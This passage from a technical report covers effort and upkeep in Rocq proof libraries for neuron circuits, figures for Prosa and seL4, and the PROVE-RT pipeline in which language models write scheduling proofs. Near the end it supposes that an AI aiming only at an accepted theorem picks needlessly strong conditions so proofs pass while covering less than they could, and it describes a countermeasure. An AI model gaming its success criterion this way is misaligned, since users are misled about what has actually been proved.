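Bahrami and colleagues do not report how many hours or lines of code their library took, but the dates give a rough idea. They tested their 2018 proofs in Coq 8.7.0 and 8.8.1. The library followed seven years later and now runs in Rocq 9.1.0. Those years also include a thesis, a new general model of circuits and new proofs of the old theorems, so they reflect the pace of a small group more than the difficulty of any one proof.

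It takes a few lines on paper to explain why a chain of delayers delays its input, but Bahrami and colleagues prove this in the library through a sequence of six earlier results. These start with the weighted sum of a single-input neuron and build up to the output of a neuron inside a circuit.

Better figures exist for Prosa, a Rocq library about whether computer tasks meet their deadlines. *PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) collects them from earlier projects. For comparison, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure for seL4, the verified core of an operating system.

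| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| CertiCAN, which certifies timing results for the CAN data network | 18,852 lines of Rocq, not counting the Prosa proofs it reuses |
| Connecting Prosa to a verified operating system | 4,135 lines, of which 1,900 translate between the two |
| Repairing Prosa proofs after a conceptually simple change to the model | Dozens of person-hours |
| Verifying seL4 | 20 person-years |

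The neuron library is a much smaller project than seL4 but needs the same kind of upkeep. A new version of Rocq may rename a lemma or change what a tactic does, which can break an old proof script even though its theorem is still true. Changes to the model can do more damage. Adding a refractory period to the neuron would change the `Neuron` record and every function that builds one. It would also make the delayer theorem false, and six of the eight propositions about archetypes use that theorem in their proofs.

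### Proofs written by AI

There seem to be no measurements of how well AI writes proofs about neuron models. The nearest evidence comes from PROVE-RT, a system in which language models turn published arguments about task scheduling into Rocq proofs that use Prosa. It works in stages:

1. It extracts the definitions, assumptions and theorems from a paper, together with their dependencies.
2. It looks up related material in Prosa's documentation.
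3. It writes the definitions and statements in Rocq, leaving the proofs as `Admitted`.
4. It fills in the proofs.

Shahriyar and colleagues report a success rate of 44.7%, while leading models given the task directly could not reliably produce valid results. Much of the difficulty comes before the proof, because papers leave assumptions implicit and the full context of one scheduling lemma can take hundreds of lines in Rocq. The models also have few examples to learn from, because Prosa is much smaller than the main libraries of formal mathematics. Work on neurons probably faces the same shortage of examples.

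PROVE-RT starts from an argument that people have already worked out, so its success rate is weak evidence about whether AI can find the central idea of a proof. For small circuits, part of that search needs no AI, because a procedure for the real numbers can work out an invariant like that of the slowly charging neuron once given the invariant's general shape. An AI would mainly have to suggest shapes to try.

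Invariants are also safe to delegate, because Rocq detects a bad one. It gives less protection against other mistakes.

| What the AI gets wrong | What happens in Rocq |
|---|---|
| A step of the proof | The kernel rejects the proof |
| The invariant | The induction fails |
| A parameter condition that is too weak | The theorem is false, so no valid proof exists |
| A parameter condition that is too strong | Rocq accepts a theorem that covers fewer circuits than it could |
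| The definition of the neuron | Rocq accepts a theorem about a different neuron |

An AI whose only goal is an accepted theorem has a reason to choose strong conditions, because they make proofs easier. For a negative loop with an external weight of 0.8, a leak factor of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, it could assume that the inhibitory weight cancels the external one. The theorem would then cover only one inhibitory weight, although the rhythm occurs for every weight from −1 to about −0.383. A user can prevent this by asking for a proof that the condition is both sufficient and necessary. Rocq would then reject a condition that was too strong or too weak.

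Rocq checks proofs, but it has no similar test for definitions. An AI can propose a model of a neuron and run it on examples, but it needs recordings from real cells to check the output against. Bahrami and colleagues needed extensive discussions with neurophysiologists to choose which properties matter, and faster proof search does not shorten that work.
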